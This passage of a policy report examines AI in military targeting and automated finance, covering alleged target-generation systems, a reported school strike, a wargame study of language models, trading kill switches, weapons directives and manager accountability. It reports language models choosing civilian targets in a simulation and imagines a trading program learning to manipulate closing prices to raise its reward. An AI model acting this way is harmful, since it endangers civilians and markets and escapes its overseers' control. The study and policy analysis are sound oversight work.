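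The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says AI needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but provides none. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. A separate directive, which the Pentagon is due to update, covers autonomous weapons.

### Israel's target-generation systems

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. For *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten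 people marked was marked wrongly. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted fifteen or twenty civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

The army disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants and describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts independently verified each target and that officers assessed proportionality for each strike. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records, so the twenty-second figure and the error rate remain allegations.

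The army has been open about a second system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

What the analysts did matters more legally than whether Lavender is "AI" or a "database". If they checked every name against independent evidence, as the army says, the list was only a source of leads. If they mostly confirmed that the target was male, they were not verifying anything, because being a man is not evidence of being a fighter. A standing allowance of fifteen civilian deaths per junior militant would also fix the acceptable toll before anyone knew what a particular strike would achieve.

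### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the impact to a US attack when speaking to the House of Representatives in May. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

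The fullest account of the cause comes from more than two dozen current and former US officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, as relayed in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, and the main targeting database still listed it as an IRGC facility. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

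AI's role is less certain than that headline suggests. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Maven system identified top-priority targets in the campaign and helped choose weapons. The anonymous officials say that the school went into Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day, and that some staff relied too much on the software because they expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg writes in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in The Straits Times, that over-reliance on AI "contributed" to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and old images.

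No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and notes Cooper's statement that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. No one has published what the officers' screens showed, how long they looked at this target, or whether Maven ranked it highly for any reason other than the label.

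People could have made this mistake without AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had the wrong location for its intended target and its databases did not show the embassy's new address. The officials' account of Minab also includes causes that have little to do with software. Pentagon leaders had cut the staff who work on civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school, although the rules did not require one to.

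AI may have mattered most for speed. Maven reportedly reduced hours of work to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished this haste from the urgency of combat, because these were planned targets in an operation that the United States chose to launch. The distinction bears directly on whether more checking was feasible under Article 57. A commander under fire can say that another hour of checking was not feasible, but that is hard to argue for a building that had been in the database for years.

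In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Criminal liability for individuals is a separate matter. According to the mission's report, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources blame the old label. Both accounts could be true, but they point to different failures, and the Pentagon's report might settle which one mattered. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

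On the officials' account, even a careful judgement about proportionality would not have saved the school, because an officer who believed the building was an IRGC facility might have expected few or no civilian deaths. The 2019 notes also make it hard to define what information was available, since the US military had the key fact but the officer approving the strike may not have. The reasonable commander test could therefore excuse her even if the organisation around her had failed to do everything feasible.

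### Testing language models on targets

Maven combines many kinds of data. The Pentagon has also signed contracts with developers of large language models for planning and decision support. Drinkall tested how three such models choose targets when they act as governments in a simulated air war.

Each run had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a port or a power station. Drinkall ran each model ten times in each of three settings, based on the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

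To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall assigned every civilian and dual-use target a fixed death count, the average from three real attacks on that type of target. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
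| Llama 3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, and deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose as the crisis went on. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Llama 3.1 was clearly worse than the other two at avoiding civilian strikes altogether, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance.

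These results look somewhat milder given the number of choices involved. A run contained up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. Choosing actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes a run. Still, a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital even once would be in serious trouble. Rare choices can also dominate the average number of deaths per strike. Nineteen strikes on power stations, at 10 deaths each, and one on a hospital give an average of 20.

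Drinkall acknowledges that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones, or versions adapted for military use, may behave differently. The menu also labelled every target correctly, so the test leaves out the mistake that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. A model that never chose a civilian target in this simulation could still have recommended the school, because the database listed it as an IRGC facility.

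### More checks or less judgement

Even so, AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed its product to re-examine the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify the target. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

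Tools like these could make the law stricter in practice. The duty to verify targets requires doing everything feasible, and what is feasible depends on the means available. If software can compare 1,000 targets with recent images in an hour, a commander who has it will find it hard to justify not using it. The same applies to precautions. Software could compare three hundred combinations of bomb and timing in place of the three a planner might compare by hand, and find one that spares the family next door.

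The case against depends on how commanders use the time they save. The new US doctrine says that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", which suggests that they will spend much of it on more strikes. Suppose people working by hand approve four targets an hour and 4% of them are wrong. With software they approve forty, and only 2% are wrong. Each strike is half as likely to be a mistake, but mistaken strikes rise fivefold, from about one every six hours to nearly one an hour. Lawyers assess proportionality one attack at a time, so they could find that every decision had improved while more civilians died.

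The officer has an average of ninety seconds per target. That may be enough time to check a label against a map, but it is probably too little to decide whether a particular advantage is worth three lives, unless she has thought about similar targets beforehand.

Supporters of faster targeting can reply that a quick campaign may shorten a war and save lives overall, and that slow human staffs have bombed the wrong building many times. This argument has some force when an enemy is firing missiles at a city, but much less when the attacker chooses targets before a war begins and sets the timetable. An air force could then use the software to check the same number of targets more thoroughly, and limit the list to as many as its officers can properly judge.

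## Rules that require someone to be able to stop the system

An officer with ninety seconds per target can refuse a strike, but other systems act too fast for anyone to approve each step. For those systems, the law mainly requires a way to stop them. Stock-market regulators have the most experience with such rules because trading programs were sending orders faster than people could read them long before banks had AI agents.

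### Checks before an order reaches the market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for clients. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's controls must reject an order before it enters the market if it would take the firm or a client over a pre-set financial limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it seems to duplicate another order. Manual checks are enough when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic.

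The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) generally requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so clients cannot raise their own limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC lets the broker use its business judgement to set the financial limits, but the broker must be able to justify them.

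The EU's rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), add controls at later stages.

| Stage | Control | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before a program goes live | Testing, and limits on its orders, positions and markets | A person chosen by senior management approves it |
| Before each order | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Software blocks the order |
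| After a set number of repeated trades | The strategy switches off | Software stops it, and a designated employee must restart it |
| During trading | Alerts within five seconds of a problem | The trader and an independent risk team respond |
| In an emergency | "Kill functionality", which cancels all orders not yet executed | The firm |

The firm must also employ enough people who understand its programs and strategies, and its compliance staff must understand at least in general terms how the programs work. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU markets regulator ESMA, concludes that the programs should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the programs' decisions.

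ESMA also says that a firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve every order. If a program chose the price, size or timing, the firm is still engaged in algorithmic trading. Under European data protection law, by contrast, enough human involvement can take a decision outside the limits on automated decisions.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

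Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the old code. The new software also reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened, the eighth server received that signal and kept sending orders because the old code could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

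In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. That averages about $170,000 for each second of the 45 minutes, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions.

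Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

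The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate a connected limit would have stopped trading within the first second. If a person had needed one minute to notice the problem and disconnect the router, Knight would have lost about $10 million at the average rate. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about as much as it lost every 70 seconds, in the agency's first case under the Market Access Rule.

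A pre-set limit acts faster than a person, and it can block the next order before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Knight's staff kept the router running while they looked for the cause. Disconnecting it would also have disrupted ordinary customers, so it was a hard decision for an engineer to make alone, and Knight had no procedure for when to do it. A limit lets the firm make that decision in advance. The EU's kill function would have helped much less, because it cancels only unexecuted orders and could not have undone the four million trades.

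### When every order is within its limits

A limit is less useful if a trader can dismiss it with a click. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. He had received 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The sales briefly lowered share prices across Europe, most sharply in the Nordic countries.

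After the Nordic crash, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' controls. ESMA now distinguishes soft blocks, which traders may override, from hard blocks, which they may not. It expects every firm to have hard blocks and says traders must not bypass them by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

Hard blocks work only if the firm sets them sensibly. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms for setting unreasonable financial limits and for using suppliers' controls without understanding how they work.

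Even a sensible limit on a trading program restricts only what someone thought to measure. On 6 May 2010, a US fund company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs then traded the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster as prices fell. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes, and began to recover only after the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how far the fund's program caused this "flash crash", but it was working as intended and no single order would have looked alarming.

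AI makes this problem harder because a program can find a strategy that nobody designed. Suppose a fund's program is allowed to place orders of up to €50,000 and hold up to €5 million of any share. The fund also owns a contract that pays more if a certain share closes above €20. The program learns that it earns more when it buys a little of that share in the last minute of each day. Every order is within its limits, but together the orders push up the closing price. EU firms must run automated checks for manipulation, but the alerts from these checks may not arrive until the next trading day. Someone then has to understand the strategy well enough to tell whether the purchases had any purpose other than raising the price.

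Testing before launch may not catch this either if the program keeps adjusting itself. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, ten adjustments that each increase a program's order size by 7% would nearly double it. The EU's AI Act does not currently fill this gap, because it does not class AI trading as high-risk.

Limits can therefore cap the harm from a strategy that nobody understands, but they don't make it lawful or sensible. They work best where the harm is easy to count, such as money lost or shares bought.

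### How to shut down a bank's agent

In October 2026, US bank regulators were asking banks about AI agents, and their questions resemble the trading rules. Reuters reports that they questioned banks of all sizes, in writing and orally, and focused on agents used in cybersecurity. They asked how banks would audit an agent and shut it down, and what stops it from exceeding its authority.

Speed matters in cybersecurity, as it does in trading, and an agent can disconnect an infected server in one second if nobody has to approve the step. But if it wrongly disconnects the server that handles card payments, customers cannot use their cards until someone reconnects it. A bank could let the agent isolate staff laptops by itself but require approval before it disconnects anything that processes payments. An attacker who reached the payment system would then have more time to do damage, so the bank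 would have to decide in advance whether that delay would be worse than a mistaken interruption to payments.

Shutting an agent down can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's mortgage to a new account, and the bank shuts the agent down after it has closed the old account but before it has opened the new one. There is then no account to receive the customer's next payment. EU trading rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut a program down without creating disorder in the market. According to Reuters, euro-zone supervisors want banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One person familiar with the supervisors' thinking said some firms still had significant gaps.

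A law can require tracing more easily than a firm can carry it out. An EU trading firm must be able to identify the program and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A bank could similarly record every file its agent opened and every message it sent. An examiner would then be able to see what the agent did and who had authorised it to work on the account, but not why it chose one step over another, since the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

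Public agencies can often deal with speed more simply, by waiting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stopped welfare payments, because a person with no other income might go hungry while waiting for a later hearing. The man whose benefit stopped at two in the morning might not get this protection in the United States. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that disability payments could stop before a hearing, partly because they do not depend on financial need. But the Court assumed that recipients would first get written notice and a chance to respond, which his agency's system did not give him.

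### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy on weapons that act by themselves is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. FAS quotes the 2012 definition, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition is almost the same.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. A commander might send a drone to search ten kilometres of front line for two hours and attack any tank it finds. If she has studied the area and knows how the drone behaves, she may have exercised appropriate judgement when she launched it, even though nobody approves each attack. The US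 government has defended this reading at the United Nations, arguing that judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can matter more than manual control.

The directive relies more on testing and pre-set limits. A weapon should finish its attacks within the period and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it should break off or prompt the operator for more instructions. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must review and approve the weapon before development and again before forces use it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the revision created a working group to support these reviews.

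| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that flies to a target chosen by an operator | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No |
| Similar gun defending an uncrewed boat, with an operator watching | No, since 2023 |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | No |
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |
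| Software that recommends a building to an officer | Probably outside the directive |

The exemption for ships makes sense. A crew that first detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, has 80 seconds to destroy it and may face several at once. The targets are also machines, so an error is less likely to kill someone, although a defensive system can still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

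The last row matters more for the strikes people have argued about most, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, like the air force's in the command-post strike, therefore probably needs no senior review, although it may influence far more attacks than an autonomous drone.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive recognises the value of human judgement but criticises its wording as ambiguous. The Arms Control Association notes that the revision still does not clarify what "appropriate levels" means. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon. Flexible wording is useful because a sailor defending a ship and a commander attacking a town need different amounts of control. But the department that wants the weapon also decides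 what is appropriate, and no outside body has to agree. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not cover law enforcement or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### A revision and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities. According to AP, he told the military and national security agencies in his memorandum to adopt AI faster, but also acknowledged the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. He called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, so the deadline fell in early September. No updated directive seems to have appeared by early December.

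A small change in the update's wording could remove the need for senior review of many offensive weapons, for example by widening the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles to cover attacks on nearby launch sites. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine already describes systems that would start actions while people monitor them.

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Such a command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation. Each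 military service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Many of the command's drones will probably be remote-controlled, and so will not count as autonomous weapons. But its approved mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, and giving each drone its own operator is expensive, because 10,000 drones in the air would need 10,000 operators. The military would need only 200 if each operator supervised 50 drones, but each would then have little chance of stopping any particular attack.

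### The argument at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of new rules often ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much understanding and influence people must keep over the use of force. The United States prefers to speak of appropriate human judgement. It argues that the existing law of war is enough and that "control" wrongly suggests a person must steer the weapon.

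Russia also opposes a new treaty and wants each state to decide how to keep control. China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow category of weapons. In a 2018 paper it described these weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone with an abort button can be stopped, so it would fall outside this description even if no one had time to press the button, but it would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Two states that both say they oppose "fully autonomous weapons" can therefore disagree about whether any exist.

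The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks, along with supervision that allows a person to step in. Like the limits on a trading program, these limits contain the damage even if nobody reacts in time. A commander who launches a drone for ten minutes over a stretch of desert she has just observed has a fair idea of what it will meet, but if the drone operates for two hours, a bus may arrive in the meantime.

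Like limits on trading, such limits on individual drones cannot prevent harm that the drones cause together. A swarm could attack sixty vehicles, each a lawful target inside the permitted area, and so block the only road civilians can use to flee.

After more than a decade of talks, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, although more than 120 states support negotiating a binding one. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons; the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The Geneva group had until the convention's 2026 review conference to work out elements of a possible agreement, but its mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

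### Whether a supplier can set the limits

Where no treaty or statute limits how the military uses AI, a company that sells it AI can try to set limits by contract, as Anthropic did. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but the two sides later clashed over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AP reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

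Anthropic argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The rules do leave a gap on autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve an attack. A promise to allow "any lawful use" would therefore permit a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the department's own reviews.

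The Pentagon answered that elected governments, not suppliers, decide how to fight. Wei and Shu (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, although they also use it to promote their own design. They point out that a supplier can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update or withdraw it, while the state remains legally responsible for what its forces do. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will still work halfway through an operation. They propose making models replaceable and keeping the rules for using them in software that the state controls.

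Wei and Shu also say that a model's output should never trigger the use of force directly, and that a designated person or institution should approve the use of force first. This requirement is very close to the limit Anthropic wanted on weapons. Wei and Shu disagree with the company mainly about who should impose it.

There are good reasons to prefer a law to a contract. Congress debates in public, and its limits would apply to every supplier. A contract is usually private, lasts a few years and binds only one company, so the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that sets fewer limits. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. By OpenAI's account, its contract bars the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive seldom requires such control, the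 clause may not prevent much. OpenAI says the contract refers to current policies, so it would not change if the directive were later relaxed.

But the Pentagon's case is weaker than it sounds when the "law" is a policy that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite or waive. Until Congress enacts a limit, telling a supplier to leave the matter to the law mostly means leaving it to the Pentagon. Such a limit would address both Anthropic's concern and the Pentagon's.

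In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses.

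Both were preliminary rulings about how the government had treated Anthropic, and neither decided whether a supplier may limit military use by contract. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another product. On that view, a supplier can refuse to sell its product for unrestricted use, but it cannot stop the military from buying from another supplier that allows such use.

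## Personal responsibility and proof of intent

Limits, off switches and contracts prevent some harm. When a system causes harm anyway, lawyers look for a person to hold responsible. A regulator can show that a manager did not take reasonable care, a prosecutor can prove that someone intended the wrong, and a war crimes court can convict a commander who failed to control her forces.

All three run into trouble when an opaque but competently deployed system causes harm nobody foresaw. One example is the fund's trading program, which learned to push up a share's closing price so that the fund's contract paid more. Suppose the fund's managers, who work in London, tested the program, set sensible limits and investigated the alerts they received. The bank on the other side of the contract still paid €3 million it would not otherwise have owed, and nobody at the fund noticed for three months. Or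 suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to attack armoured vehicles, and it mistakes a minibus for one and kills nine civilians.

### Reasonable steps

The UK's Senior Managers Regime holds named people responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) describes it as combining named responsibility with reasonable steps. To punish a manager for her firm's breach, a regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for that part of the business, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a code of conduct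 separately requires her to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control.

A breach by the fund would be fairly easy to prove, because the UK's civil rules on market manipulation depend mostly on the effect of a trade and do not require intent. It may be harder to establish which manager was responsible. The FCA and the PRA told Parliament that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus on the head of operations, who usually runs the technology, but doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT or risk. The fund's head of trading would probably have to show what she did.

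Regulators have already fined a manager over technology that another company ran. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. The PRA criticised him for not properly checking the supplier's assurances that it was ready before relying on them. A manager who relies on a developer's test results for an AI model could be in a similar position.

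The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can yet fix this, so she adds safeguards. The tool cuts the average time to resolve a customer's case from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

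How far she is to blame probably depends a lot on how soon she finds out, because her duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones. If the tool handles 400 cases a week, it fails about 20 customers a week. It would be hard to blame her for the first week if the pilot gave no sign of the problem. But a colleague who checked 100 random cases each week would find about five failures in the first check. If she arranged no such check and learned of the failures from complaints three months later, the tool would have harmed about 260 people.

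### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA published

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) for doing too little about AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools and that fear of personal liability might be slowing adoption.

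The Mills Review followed in July. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive who led it, said the framework assumed decisions "made by people, approved by people", and that AI changes this, Health & Protection reports. The review found the Senior Managers Regime robust where AI has little autonomy, but found that opacity grows as systems act more independently, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that no respondent argued for changing the accountability model itself. That may be only because firms would not want a stricter test than "reasonable steps" and consumer groups would not want a weaker one. The recommendations listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) include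 monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules to it, but none defines reasonable steps for a manager.

On 19 October the FCA published the examples of good and poor practice it had promised in March in response to the committee. The 20 short case studies add no new requirements, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that senior managers do not have to be experts in a model's technical detail, but they need to understand enough to oversee and challenge its use. They should also seek information and expertise where they need it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems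 appeared.

The financial lawyer Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the publication "shines little light" on what the regulator expects. He has a point. Parliament asked how much a manager must understand, and the FCA in effect replied that the manager must understand enough. That is little help when even the developers cannot explain the system. In the FCA's defence, a detailed checklist would soon be out of date, and managers might follow it without thinking. The FCA says it will update the examples. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out an aim, shared with the regulators, to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

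A manager can do much to oversee a trading program without following its calculations. She can decide what it may trade, who tests it, how soon she hears about problems and what would make her stop it. She can also find out what the program is rewarded for, which the developers usually write down. The fund's program received a higher reward whenever the contract paid out. Anyone who knew that could have asked whether it might learn to move the closing price, even if no expert could predict which trades it would use.

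So "nobody foresaw it" would not be a complete defence for the head of trading, because the FCA could reply that a careful manager would have asked. A fine would be much harder to justify if the fund had kept the contract out of the program's data and score, and the same pattern of trades had appeared for reasons no expert could reconstruct. Company law would not help the bank that lost €3 million either. King's Business Review's *Can the UK’s legal system hold AI models to account* explains that directors owe their duties of care and independent judgement only to their own company.

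### How a program's design proved intent

Fraud and some forms of market manipulation require proof of a state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most lower courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

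In 2010 Congress made spoofing a specific offence in futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling an order is legal, and traders do it constantly. The offence therefore depends on what the trader intended when placing the order.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, was the first person to face a criminal trial for spoofing under this law. In a simplified example of his method, a contract is trading at $100.00 and he wants to buy it for less. His program places a small order to buy at $99.98, followed by several very large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and one of them sells to him at $99.98. The program then cancels the large orders and does the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. Each cycle took less than a second, and he made about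 $1.4 million in under three months in 2011.

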